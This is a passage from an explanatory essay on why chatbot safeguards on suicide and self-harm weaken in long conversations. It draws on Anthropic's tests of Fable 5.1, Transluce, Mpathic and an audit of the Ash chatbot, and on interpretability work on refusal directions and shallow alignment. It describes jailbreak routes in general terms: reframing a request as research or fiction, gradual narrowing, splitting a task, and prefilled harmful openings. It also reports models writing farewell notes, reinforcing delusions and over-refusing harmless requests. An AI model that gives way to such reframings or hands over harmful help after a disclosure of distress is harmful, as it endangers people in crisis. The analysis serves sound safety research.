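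Scores also drop in conversations about topics other than self-harm. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% on single messages about child safety and 84% on conversations, while its scores on elections were 99.67% and 90%. The rubrics differ, so the sizes of the drops can't be compared, but much of the explanation is probably something common to conversations on any topic.

### What the system prompt changes

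The model receives the system prompt and the conversation so far every time it replies. An instruction about self-harm is therefore still there on the thirtieth turn, though the model may give it less weight by then.

The prompt greatly reduced failures on self-harm. If Anthropic ran 50 conversations in each condition, which would fit its published margins, Fable 5.1 failed 20 without the prompt and three with it, while Fable 5 went from 21 failures to none. Fable 5's true failure rate with the prompt could still be up to about 6%, because a model with that rate would have nearly a 5% chance of passing all 50 conversations (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045).

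The same prompt made no clear difference on elections. Fable 5.1 scored 90% without it and 88% with it, and Opus 5 scored 91% both times. So the improvement on self-harm probably comes from the prompt's guidance on that topic. A developer building on the API couldn't expect the same gain from a general reminder to be careful.

In its August 2026 evaluation, Transluce compared the consumer apps of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the versions that developers use through the API. The three companies gave it special access to do this. Transluce found that the apps added banners showing crisis resources, but the models were not generally safer there.

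The two findings can both be true. Transluce tested models released up to July 2026, so its results don't include Fable 5.1, and its conclusion covers several companies' products and a wider set of behaviours. Anthropic's experts also know what their rubric penalises when they revise the prompt, as they did with the line about relief. Fixing a fault that a test has found is reasonable, but it tends to raise the score on that test more than the scores on tests written by other people. The rise from 60% to 94% is good evidence that a prompt can correct known faults, but weaker evidence that claude.ai is safer by the same amount in situations Anthropic didn't test.

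### Four ways a refusal weakens

Anthropic's reviewers also read conversations on topics other than self-harm and found that Fable 5.1 didn't always maintain its safety judgements as a conversation went on. Sometimes it helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes it declined something but later became less strict about it. Anthropic says that neither pattern was pervasive and that the claude.ai prompt partly corrects them.

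A model can produce material it first refused when the user asks again and gives a respectable reason, such as research. In conversations about violent extremism, Fable 5.1 was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist once the user had called the request an academic or historical exercise. In some child-safety conversations, Fable 5.1 accepted a protective purpose and gave too much practical detail. Anthropic considers the consequences limited because child-protection literature contains similar detail.

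Schoene and Canca (2025) tested six widely available models in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'* and showed that safeguards on suicide and self-harm could fail in this way. When they did, the models disregarded the user's intent and produced detailed harmful content.

Developers can't simply train a model to ignore stated purposes, because many of them are true. The model's mistake is to let a newly stated purpose replace what the user said earlier. Someone writing an essay on suicide can also be suicidal, so the essay doesn't make the earlier message less worrying.

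Models have become better at maintaining refusals on suicide and self-harm. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes a follow-up by Schoene and Canca, who held hundreds of conversations with eight chatbots about 16 conditions. Most of the models withstood repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. On many other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder, the safeguards failed with very little prompting. The most recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81% of the time on sensitive mental health questions.

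That figure comes from conversations designed to make the models fail, so ordinary users would see a much lower rate. Still, the contrast between conditions suggests that the models learned to be careful about suicide and self-harm in particular, rather than a general rule about keeping a vulnerable person's earlier messages in mind. One chatbot gave advice on hiding symptoms of postpartum depression from a doctor because the user said a character in a novel wanted to.

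**The user may ask for help with writing** rather than for information. In Transluce's evaluation, many of the worrying replies from recent models came when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. These models would still help with creative writing when the details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide. In a few cases they helped someone prepare for death, for example by working on farewell notes.

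Transluce built its conversations around 157 simulated users, many designed as difficult cases. It used automated judges to score 14 behaviours, which it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic looked for patterns in real chats and shared anonymised findings, but not the chats themselves, according to Axios' *Study*.

A farewell note contains no dangerous facts and may read like an affectionate letter to a sister. A guardrail that checks for instructions or technical details will not flag it, because the danger depends entirely on who is writing and why. Training that judges a model mainly by the content of its answers has the same weakness, unless the specification for a safe answer also covers the user's situation. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" a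 user's distress in such requests and still help with the task.

It is unclear how harmful this is. Transluce calls creative writing a grey area, and half of its 14 behaviours are exploratory, meaning their effect on people in crisis is less well understood. Writing about suicidal thoughts might give one person some relief but help another rehearse a plan. During the research, a friend showed Schwettmann suicide fiction they had been writing with Claude, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann herself might react. Such a story is fictional, but it concerns real people and possibly a real intention.

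A user can narrow a request gradually, starting with a general subject and asking for something slightly more specific in each message. Because each step is small, a model that compares each request only with the previous one may never find a clear place to stop. Comparing the latest request with the first would show how far the conversation had moved.

Attackers use a related approach on cybersecurity. Trajectory Labs' testers reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1, and in ten of them they had split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow individually. The testers never told the model the overall goal, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated it. Each of Fable 5.1's replies was acceptable on its own, so judging each message more strictly would have helped only if the model also refused a lot of legitimate work.

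People in distress often start with something safer, such as poor sleep or an argument, and move slowly toward the subject of self-harm, sometimes without planning to. Mpathic tested six major models on such conversations. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the suicide test used 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The models did fairly well when the risk was explicit, but nearly all struggled with subtler signs.

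Mpathic released the findings in *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) when it launched its own benchmark, and leading labs pay it for advice on the same problem. Both give it a commercial reason to find room for improvement. But Transluce, which had no benchmark to sell, also found that recent models handled obvious crises much better than ambiguous ones.

Danielle Schlosser, Mpathic's co-founder, partly blames training for helpfulness. She told Axios that "the model usually wants to agree with the user", which becomes a problem when the user's goal is dangerous. Early agreement also makes later disagreement harder. If a model accepts a hopeless view of someone's life on the third turn, it has to contradict itself to challenge that view on the tenth.

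Transluce also saw models agree too readily in simulated conversations about delusions and mania. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced them in 69% to 82% of the conversations. The newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%, so developers differ widely in how far they have reduced the problem.

**Sheer length.** Schlosser also says that the quality of advice tends to fall in extended conversations, and OpenAI has acknowledged the same weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards. Length gives the model more chances to fail, as in the arithmetic above, and it puts a worrying early message further from the question the model is answering. (What happens inside the model is a separate matter.)

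The effect of conversation length is hard to isolate because long conversations usually also contain more disclosures, more pressure and more of the model's own earlier replies. A test could place the same disclosure and later request in two conversations, one short and one padded with a long exchange about an unrelated topic such as cooking. If the model failed more often in the padded version, the extra length would be the likely cause.

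The main tests are too short to show how guardrails hold up over much longer use. Transluce's 50,000 conversations contain a little over a million messages, or about 20 each, half of them from the user. Mpathic's role plays are similar in length. A person who talks to a chatbot every night for a month could exchange many times that number of messages.

### A helpline and the requested material in one reply

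A model can partly refuse a harmful request and partly fulfil it in the same reply. According to Axios, Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same response. A model may encourage the user to seek support and then write a farewell note, a suicide story or a narrative that reinforces a delusion.

A harmful reply that expresses concern and includes a helpline number is still an improvement over older systems, which were more likely to produce the material with no expression of concern. Some users will contact the helpline, but the reply still gives users the harmful material they asked for.

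A model can offer support and still produce harmful output when it has learned supportive behaviour and task completion as separate habits. It responds to distress in the message by expressing concern and naming a crisis line, but it can still carry out the request unless training has also taught it to stop some tasks once the risk is clear.

A model can similarly give harmful help while refusing. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user repeatedly reframed a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Fable 5.1 declined every time, but while explaining its refusal it described how someone could construct such a list. Anthropic notes that this description could make the task easier. A grader who looked only for the finished list would have passed the conversation.

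Tests that score each behaviour separately can also miss conversations in which a model offers support and still supplies harmful material. Suppose a model gives a crisis line in 90 of 100 risky conversations and supplies harmful material in 20. At least ten conversations must contain both, because only ten lack the crisis line, and as many as 20 might. If the developer raises the first figure to 100 and changes nothing else, the model looks more supportive, but just as many people receive the harmful material. Counting the conversations in which the model both offers support and withholds the material would be more informative than either rate.

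GeekWire reports that GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm in Mpathic's tests, although the evaluators thought it wasn't always proactive enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, which also covered how well a model detected and interpreted the risk.

### Should a disclosure bind the rest of the conversation?

Suppose someone tells a chatbot they intend to hurt themselves, and the chatbot responds well. Ten minutes later, the same person asks for related information and says it's for a class. Should the earlier message still determine how the chatbot answers?

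Schoene and Canca argue that disclosing an imminent intent to harm oneself or others should consistently activate strict protections, and they ask what, if anything, should be able to switch those protections off. A new purpose for the request is a poor reason to do so, because a user can state one in seconds without retracting the disclosure.

They also point out that slowing someone down between thought and action can protect against impulsive behaviour. On this view, a safeguard that can be bypassed is still useful if it delays the person until the impulse weakens. It can't do that if the person can get past it with one sentence saying the request is for a class.

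Wrongly believing the story is also a worse mistake than wrongly doubting it. A student who needs the information for a class can get it from a teacher or a library, but a person at risk who gets it from the model may die.

One objection to this rule is that people sometimes say they want to die when they are embarrassed or tired. A model that misreads one such remark would treat the user as a danger to themselves for the rest of the conversation. The rule also needs to stop applying at some point. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, a disclosure in March could still affect how it answers a question about a novel in September, long after the person has recovered. A nurse who once mentioned her own depression might find the chatbot less useful at work than her colleagues do.

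A rule that ended the conversation after a disclosure would also guarantee the kind of withdrawal that Judd and colleagues warn may discourage people from seeking help.

The most troubling objection to locking a conversation after someone discloses their intent is that people would learn to disclose less. Northeastern University reports that hiding the user's intent made safeguards more likely to fail across all the chatbots. Someone whose honest message locked the conversation could start a new one without mentioning their intent. The new conversation would then give the model less cause for caution and nothing to prompt an offer of support.

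An invented example shows how much the benefit of a strict rule could depend on whether people still disclose their intent. Of 100 people at risk who ask for dangerous information, 80 disclose their intent first. The model withholds the information from 60% of those who disclose and 20% of those who don't, so it protects 48 + 4 = 52 people. With a perfectly reliable rule to withhold it from everyone who discloses, the model would protect 80 + 4 = 84 people if 80 still disclosed. If the rule made half of them stop disclosing, the model would protect 40 + 12 = 52, the same as before, and 40 fewer people would have told it they were in danger.

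Whether a binding rule saves lives therefore depends partly on how real people react to it, which developers can't learn from simulated users. It probably also depends on what the rule makes the model do. People have a strong reason to hide their distress if mentioning it ends the conversation. They have much less reason if the model keeps talking, answers their other questions, and withholds only the information or practical help that could contribute to a suicide.

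That narrower rule has most of the advantages Schoene and Canca want and avoids much of the harm that concerns Judd and colleagues. It resembles the instruction in Claude's published system prompt to withhold such information after someone has mentioned distress. It mainly disadvantages people who disclosed something and then had a legitimate need for the same details, who must be few compared with everyone who asks about suicide. It seems better justified than either ignoring an earlier disclosure or refusing everything after one.

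It would still be hard to apply to writing. A poem about wanting to die and a farewell letter to a parent may use many of the same words, and the model would have to decide whether it was helping someone express a feeling or prepare for suicide. Asking the person directly would often be the best next step, but they might not answer truthfully.

The rule also needs a way to expire. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs into later conversations, last only for a limited time. That avoids treating someone as suicidal forever, but no fixed period will suit everyone, because a person may be safe within a day or still at risk months later. The model may also receive no new information in between.

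## What do models learn when they are trained to refuse?

Safety training rewards a model for good answers to a limited set of requests, and more than one rule fits those examples. The model could learn to decline anything that would help someone do harm, or it could learn to decline messages that resemble the harmful ones in its training, which would get nearly the same reward. The two rules lead to different answers only when someone words a harmful request in a new way.

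Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why refusals can fail at that point, and more than one may be true of the same model. Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, with fewer than ten billion parameters, because outside researchers can't examine the internals of Claude or ChatGPT.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in training

A chatbot learns to be safe, but it also learns to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argued that a user can set these goals against one another, and called this "competing objectives". Suppose a message includes a harmless-looking instruction that makes a refusal awkward to write. The model complies because training has penalised it for ignoring harmless instructions, and a refusal then no longer fits the text the model has started.

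Their other explanation was "mismatched generalization". A model learns language from an enormous range of text but safety from a much narrower set of examples. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual format that its safety training never covered, and answer as if it had no such training.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with jailbreaks based on them. The attacks succeeded on all 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing, and on more than 96% of requests overall. One kind of jailbreak discouraged the phrases that refusals usually contain. When the researchers reversed it to encourage those phrases, it never worked, which fits their explanation.

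These results show that the two ideas predict well where refusals fail. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside a model, since a jailbreak can work for a reason its designer didn't intend. Both models are more than three years old, although *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still relies on the same explanations. Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger wouldn't solve the problem by itself, which fits AISI's later finding that capability has almost no relationship with resistance to attack.

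Reframing a request as research is a clear case of competing objectives, because helping a researcher is normally right. With self-harm, the conflict can arise without any trick. When someone in distress asks for help with a farewell note, doing the task well and keeping the person safe require different responses.

### A small part of the model's internal state

As a language model reads a message, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, known as its internal state. Researchers can compare these lists for two groups of requests, usually harmful ones that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers:

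refusal direction = average state on the harmful requests − average state on the harmless requests

The result is a direction, like north-east on a map, but in a space with thousands of dimensions instead of two. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one such direction largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made a model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made the model refuse harmless ones.

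A refusal could then fail even though the model had interpreted the request correctly. Much of the information the model extracts from a request might not affect whether it refuses, and a reworded request would only have to weaken one narrow signal to avoid a refusal.

Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their finding might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also couldn't say what the direction represents. The harmful requests in their comparison were also the ones the models refused, so the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

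Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, that several directions, not just one, each control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Some were independent in a strict sense, meaning that interfering with one didn't change the effect of another. Together, these directions still make up a small part of the models' internal state.

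Refusal may also draw on only a small part of what the model knows. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied OLMo-3, an open model whose developer also publishes versions saved during training. The model's representation of right and wrong formed during its initial training on text, and later training adjusted it once without rebuilding it. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest precursor (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so later training had built most of the refusal mechanism from scratch.

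Reblitz-Richardson then used 42 matched pairs of requests to test what influences refusal. OLMo-3's refusals responded to a narrow signal of harm but not to the rest of the model's moral knowledge, and about three quarters of what influenced them lay outside that knowledge.

This isn't true of every model. Llama's refusals seemed to draw on much broader moral content, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, could reach or abandon a refusal during that reasoning.

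### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to separate harmfulness from refusal inside a model by examining its internal state at two points in the input. At the last word of the user's request, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the whole input, after the markers that chat software adds automatically, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

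The model's mistakes showed the difference. A harmless request that the model wrongly refused looked like other harmless requests at the earlier point and like other refused requests at the later one. Harmful requests that it wrongly answered showed the reverse. In Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues, the directions for harm and refusal had a similarity of only about 0.1. (To say that a model "judges" a request harmful is shorthand for a pattern in these numbers.)

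To test causation, the researchers gave a model a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but the answer stayed "No" when they strengthened the refusal signal, which they took to mean that the model's judgement hadn't changed.

The result for the harm signal is convincing, but the result for refusal is less so. A model might answer "No" because it still classifies the request as harmless, or because something has made it more likely to use negative words in general. A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* questioned what refusal meant in this test, and the researchers replied that the refusal signal may work shallowly, by prompting the words of a refusal rather than a decision to decline.

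Still, a gap between judging a request harmful and refusing it would explain why persuasion works. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from Qwen2's own harm signal and tested it on harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past the model's refusals. The detector classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. This means Qwen2 often answered requests that its own signal marked as harmful.

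Teaching such a model to recognise more kinds of harm wouldn't be enough, because its recognition doesn't reliably affect its answer. Rein and colleagues saw something similar in the responses of models that recognised a crisis but left out the help a clinician wanted. *HARC* (2026) describes training that links the harm and refusal signals, which improved safety without reducing the model's general abilities.

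### The opening words of an answer

In 2024, refusals were so uniform that Llama 2's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training had taught models little more than these openings. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model writes.)

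A version of Llama 2 with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When researchers started its answers with an apology and the beginning of a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, also without safety training, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned from ordinary text that a refusal doesn't usually turn into instructions, so safety training only had to make them more likely to start with a refusal.

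Qi and colleagues then compared versions of each model with and without safety training, token by token. On harmful answers, the two versions differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training did little to stop an answer that had already started badly. The safety-trained models almost never started a harmful answer themselves, but when given enough of one, they continued it harmfully more than half the time.

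The usual training doesn't correct this. People who write example answers don't normally write one that begins harmfully and then stops. When a model learns from rewards on its own answers, it soon opens with a refusal almost every time, so it rarely produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

Llama 2 and the first Gemma are old models, and developers can now train against the problem. Qi and colleagues reduced it by adding training examples that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting training examples in stages roughly tripled the effect of safety training over the whole answer, compared with a standard method. OpenAI's safe-completion training scores the full answer, so a safe opening gets no reward if the rest is unsafe. Yuan and colleagues found that this training maintained or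 improved safety in every category they tested.

Models may also have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs that an answer is harmful become clearer as it continues, though they appear mainly at the special markers that open a model's turn and only faintly in ordinary words.

Some newer failures, in which harmful content followed a cautious opening, don't fit Qi and colleagues' account. Grok 4 Fast often gave a warning and then the dangerous details, and Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a question about drugs before giving related practical advice. In the 2024 experiments, an opening refusal nearly always led to a safe answer.

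### Is refusal shared across topics?

If a model learns to refuse in general, training it on one topic should protect the others, but if it learns each topic separately, developers have to cover them one at a time. The evidence suggests that models use much of the same mechanism to refuse across topics, but recognise different harms in partly different ways.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2. The directions for hate speech and help with crime had a similarity of 0.92, compared with only 0.42 for hate speech and requests that lacked the information needed to answer them. The directions for harm topics were close together, and the larger differences were between reasons for declining.

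To separate a request's subject from the reason for refusing it, the researchers rewrote requests to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. With one rewriting, the number of answers that declined on grounds of ability rather than safety rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings had smaller effects and two had none. The directions therefore match the reason for refusing more closely than the subject, but not perfectly.

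Several other studies also found a mixture:

- *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes internal features that several harm topics shared even though the researchers had tried to separate the topics.
- In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), changing a model to refuse one topic also affected neighbouring topics, most strongly in the better-aligned models. Those models presumably refused many of the requests already, which would make the carry-over look larger.
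- *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports features in one model that mainly affected refusals in their own category. One of its two categories was requests to reveal the system prompt, which isn't a harm topic.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for what remains of a topic once the general idea of harm is gone. They calculated a harm direction for each of 11 topics and another for all the topics pooled, then subtracted the overlap:

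topic-specific part = topic's harm direction − the part of it that lies along the general harm direction

They added each topic-specific part to harmless requests and asked three models whether the requests could cause harm. The parts for adult content and for hate and violence made the models judge harmless requests as harmful much more often. Those for child abuse and physical harm had smaller effects, and several others had almost none. Ranked by effect size, the topics fell in nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

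The effects on refusal were less consistent. In Qwen2.5, the hate and violence part raised harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals 1% of the time. The part for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time. A model can therefore rate a topic as very harmful without refusing often, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' work. Self-harm has no separate result because the test groups it under physical harm with assault and weapon making.

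Weakening a model's refusals on one topic can also weaken them on others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, weakened a model's refusals on one topic and measured how often it still refused requests on others. The table shows refusal rates for Mistral 7B. "General safety" is a broad category taken from several tests of harmful requests.

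| Topic tested | Original model | Cybersecurity weakened | General safety weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| General safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% |

When Mushtaq and colleagues weakened Mistral's refusals on general safety, it refused less on nearly every topic. Its cybersecurity refusals fell by about 57 percentage points, as much as its general safety refusals. Weakening its cybersecurity refusals left those on bias and privacy almost unchanged. The second model, Qwen 2.5, also lost far more refusals from weakening general safety refusals than from weakening cybersecurity refusals. The researchers found that general safety overlapped with all the other topics inside Mistral, while cybersecurity mainly resembled general safety.

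Protection may not spread across topics as easily as damage does. A fault in a part of the model that refusals share can disable them on many topics, but even when that part works, the model won't refuse a harm it doesn't recognise.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, came closest to testing whether protection spreads across topics. At OpenAI, they replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. They then compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of ordinary training, using 19 tests of behaviour unrelated to health, such as deception and cheating on coding tasks. The model trained on health conversations did better on 17 of them, and the average improvement across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. In a separate experiment,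 training on other subjects, with no health or science conversations, also improved results on health and mental health.

That is good evidence that a general disposition can carry over to new subjects. But the researchers didn't train refusals on one harm topic and test them on another, so the result doesn't show that better protection on biology would help with self-harm. Schoene and Canca's results are evidence against this, since most of the chatbots they tested kept refusing on suicide but gave way easily on eating disorders. Developers also train models to respond differently to different topics, and learning to refuse someone in crisis supportively may do little to help a model refuse a fraudster.

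### Do over-refusal and easy manipulation share one cause?

One popular explanation covers both kinds of failure. It says that models respond to surface cues, such as alarming words, instead of to what a request means. The argument has three steps:

1. Models refuse harmless requests because those requests contain alarming cues.
2. Models answer disguised harmful requests because the disguise removes the cues.
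3. Reliance on cues therefore causes both failures, and a model cured of one should also be cured of the other.

There is strong evidence that models refuse some harmless requests because of particular words. According to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), XSTest's designers attributed over-refusal to sensitivity to certain words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that Shi and colleagues traced it in 2024 to models' attention to harmful-sounding words. In the experiments in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), removing only the trigger words from harmless messages sharply reduced refusals by classifiers built to catch prompt attacks.

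The evidence on disguised requests is mixed. Style alone can make a large difference. *Which Words a Model Fears* cites a study by Bisconti and colleagues in which harmful requests written in verse succeeded up to 18 times as often as the same kind of request in prose. Safety classifiers can also learn misleading cues. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that adding a refusal phrase to the start of harmful answers caused all seven classifiers tested to mark some of them as harmless. One widely used training set contained no harmful answers that began with a refusal, so a classifier trained on it could easily learn to treat the phrase as a sign of safety.

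But in one experiment, a model over-refused because of alarming words and still recognised harm without them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested a Qwen model on four sets of 120 requests: harmful and harmless, each with and without alarming words. The model refused 59% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming and 100% of the harmful requests with the alarming words taken out. It has only 1.5 billion parameters, and the requests were direct, so a more elaborate disguise might have worked.

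The conclusion that both failures have one cause is the least certain step. If it were right, the models that most often refuse harmless requests should also be the easiest to manipulate. OR-Bench, a large test of over-refusal, instead found that safer models tend to refuse harmless requests more often. Joad and colleagues found that strengthening any of their refusal directions increased both correct and incorrect refusals. Both results suggest that models have a general level of caution that training can raise or lower. They don't rule out cues as a further cause, because differences in caution between models could hide differences in how much the models rely on cues.

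Claude is a more direct counterexample to the idea that refusing acceptable requests and failing self-harm conversations have a shared cause. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 declined none of the acceptable requests in Anthropic's tests but failed 40% of its self-harm conversations. With the claude.ai prompt, it handled the conversations much better but became slightly more likely to refuse acceptable requests, whereas fixing a shared cause should have improved both.

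There could still be a single cause. Anthropic may have trained Claude on so many alarming but harmless requests that it learned better cues without learning to rely on meaning. In that case, Anthropic's tests of acceptable requests might miss the weakness. Some of the failed conversations also contained clumsy support rather than a refusal that gave way, so not all of them are evidence about manipulation.

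The reply is plausible for a single disguised request, but it doesn't explain many failures in conversation well. When a user says they want to die and then asks for the same information "for a class", the alarming words are still in the conversation. A request for a farewell letter may contain no alarming words at all. A model could understand each message correctly on its own and still fail because it didn't connect them.

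Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that the common cause could instead be a weak connection between judging harm and refusing. That would explain why a model refuses some requests it judges harmless and answers some it judges harmful. Alarming words could still trigger a refusal directly, however the model judges the request. Together, these two explanations fit the evidence on single requests better than cues alone.

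Zhao and colleagues examined single requests, so it is unknown whether this also explains failures in long conversations. Researchers could follow a model's harm signal from the moment a user discloses a wish to die until the model complies with a harmful request. If the signal fades, the model needs to keep track of the risk for longer. If it stays strong while the model helps anyway, better detection won't fix the problem, and developers would need to train the model to act on that signal.

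## How often do these failures reach real users, and what do added safeguards catch?

Nearly all the failure rates so far come from requests that researchers wrote or from simulated users. Real conversations are private, so outsiders can rarely study them. In one large audit of real use, a mental health chatbot almost always gave crisis resources when users mentioned suicide or self-injury. But the chatbot company's own employees led the audit, and they counted missing referrals, not harmful answers.

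### An audit of 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined how Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI, handled 20,000 conversations with users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which has an interest in showing that Ash is safe. The other two are at Northwestern University and New York University.

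Ash has two safeguards that work separately. The conversational model is meant to recognise a risk and give crisis resources in its reply. A classifier reads only the user's messages. Its first stage flags anything that might indicate suicide or self-injury, and a slower second stage filters out false alarms. If the second stage confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more strictly for up to five turns.

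The researchers drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. A judge model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. September conversations counted as flagged if at least one check found such signs, while December conversations needed at least three. Two clinical psychologists read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

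| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Ash's classifier also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for the psychologists to read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash gave crisis resources in its reply | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The three misses are 0.015% of all the conversations, or 0.38% of the 800 the judge flagged. Stamatis and colleagues call the second figure the end-to-end failure rate, because it includes only cases that got past both safeguards.

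All three misses involved self-injury, not suicide. In one, the only sign was an ambiguous abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash helped the user calm down without giving a number, although that user had received crisis resources a week earlier. The researchers consider these more edge cases than true misses. That seems fair for the first, but the other two resemble the incomplete referrals that Rein and colleagues found in simulated conversations.

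### Why 0.38% is a minimum

No psychologist read the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag. If one in 1,000 of those contained a risk that Ash also missed, that would add about 19 misses to the three. For this reason, the researchers describe their figure as a lower bound.

The stricter rule in December may also have hidden some misses. All three known misses came from September, when a single flag sent a conversation to the psychologists. In December, a similar conversation that the judge flagged only once or twice would not have reached them.

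The 800 flagged conversations also include 264 that turned out to contain no risk. Ash couldn't have failed in those, so counting them lowers the failure rate. Without them, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%, and it would be higher still if some of the classifier's 456 flags were false alarms. Three failures are too few for a precise estimate, since 3 in 800 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.1%.

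The audit passed a conversation if the user got crisis resources from either safeguard, so Ash could have passed by showing a banner even if it also gave a harmful answer. The result is good evidence that Ash rarely leaves out a referral, but little evidence of how often a refusal gives way.

The figure may not carry over to a general chatbot. Slingshot AI trained Ash on psychotherapy data and its classifier on real use of the app. People also open Ash to talk about their mental health, and roughly 2.7% of the audited conversations seem to have contained a risk. A general chatbot has to detect the same signs among far more requests about homework, code and crime novels. The audit also didn't measure false alarms, which matter more in a general chatbot because a crisis banner is much more out of place there than in a mental health app.

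### Higher failure rates on test sets

The same researchers tested Ash and three OpenAI models on four published tests, this time without Ash's classifier. They ran the OpenAI models through the API, so the results don't include the safeguards ChatGPT adds around the model. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in three of the tests. The first two rows come from one test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

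| Requests about suicide and self-harm | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky requests | 0.4% | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| The same, after the user gives an innocent purpose | 10% | 13% | 54% | 23% |
| Blunt requests from SimpleSafetyTests (includes eating disorders) | 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schoene and Canca's suicide jailbreak | 0.09% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to about half the requests in one test and almost none in the other two. The campaign group's test has only ten requests on this topic, and the judge counted an answer as harmful even if it only presented self-harm as normal. The jailbreak was a fixed script that Schoene and Canca had already published, and it also failed almost every time against an older model, GPT-4o.

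Giving an innocent purpose for a request made Ash 25 times as likely to give a harmful answer. In the real app, the classifier might have caught some of those requests, but showing a banner wouldn't have removed the answer.

Stamatis and colleagues rightly conclude that test sets can misestimate how a system performs in real use, but their comparison overstates the difference. They give Ash's failure rate on tests about suicide and self-injury as 0.4% to 11.27%. The higher figure is the share of the RAND study's 30 questions that Ash answered directly, and some of those were harmless questions about statistics. Ash's more obvious fault on that test was excessive caution, since it directly answered only about 5% of the safest questions, while all three OpenAI models answered 100%.

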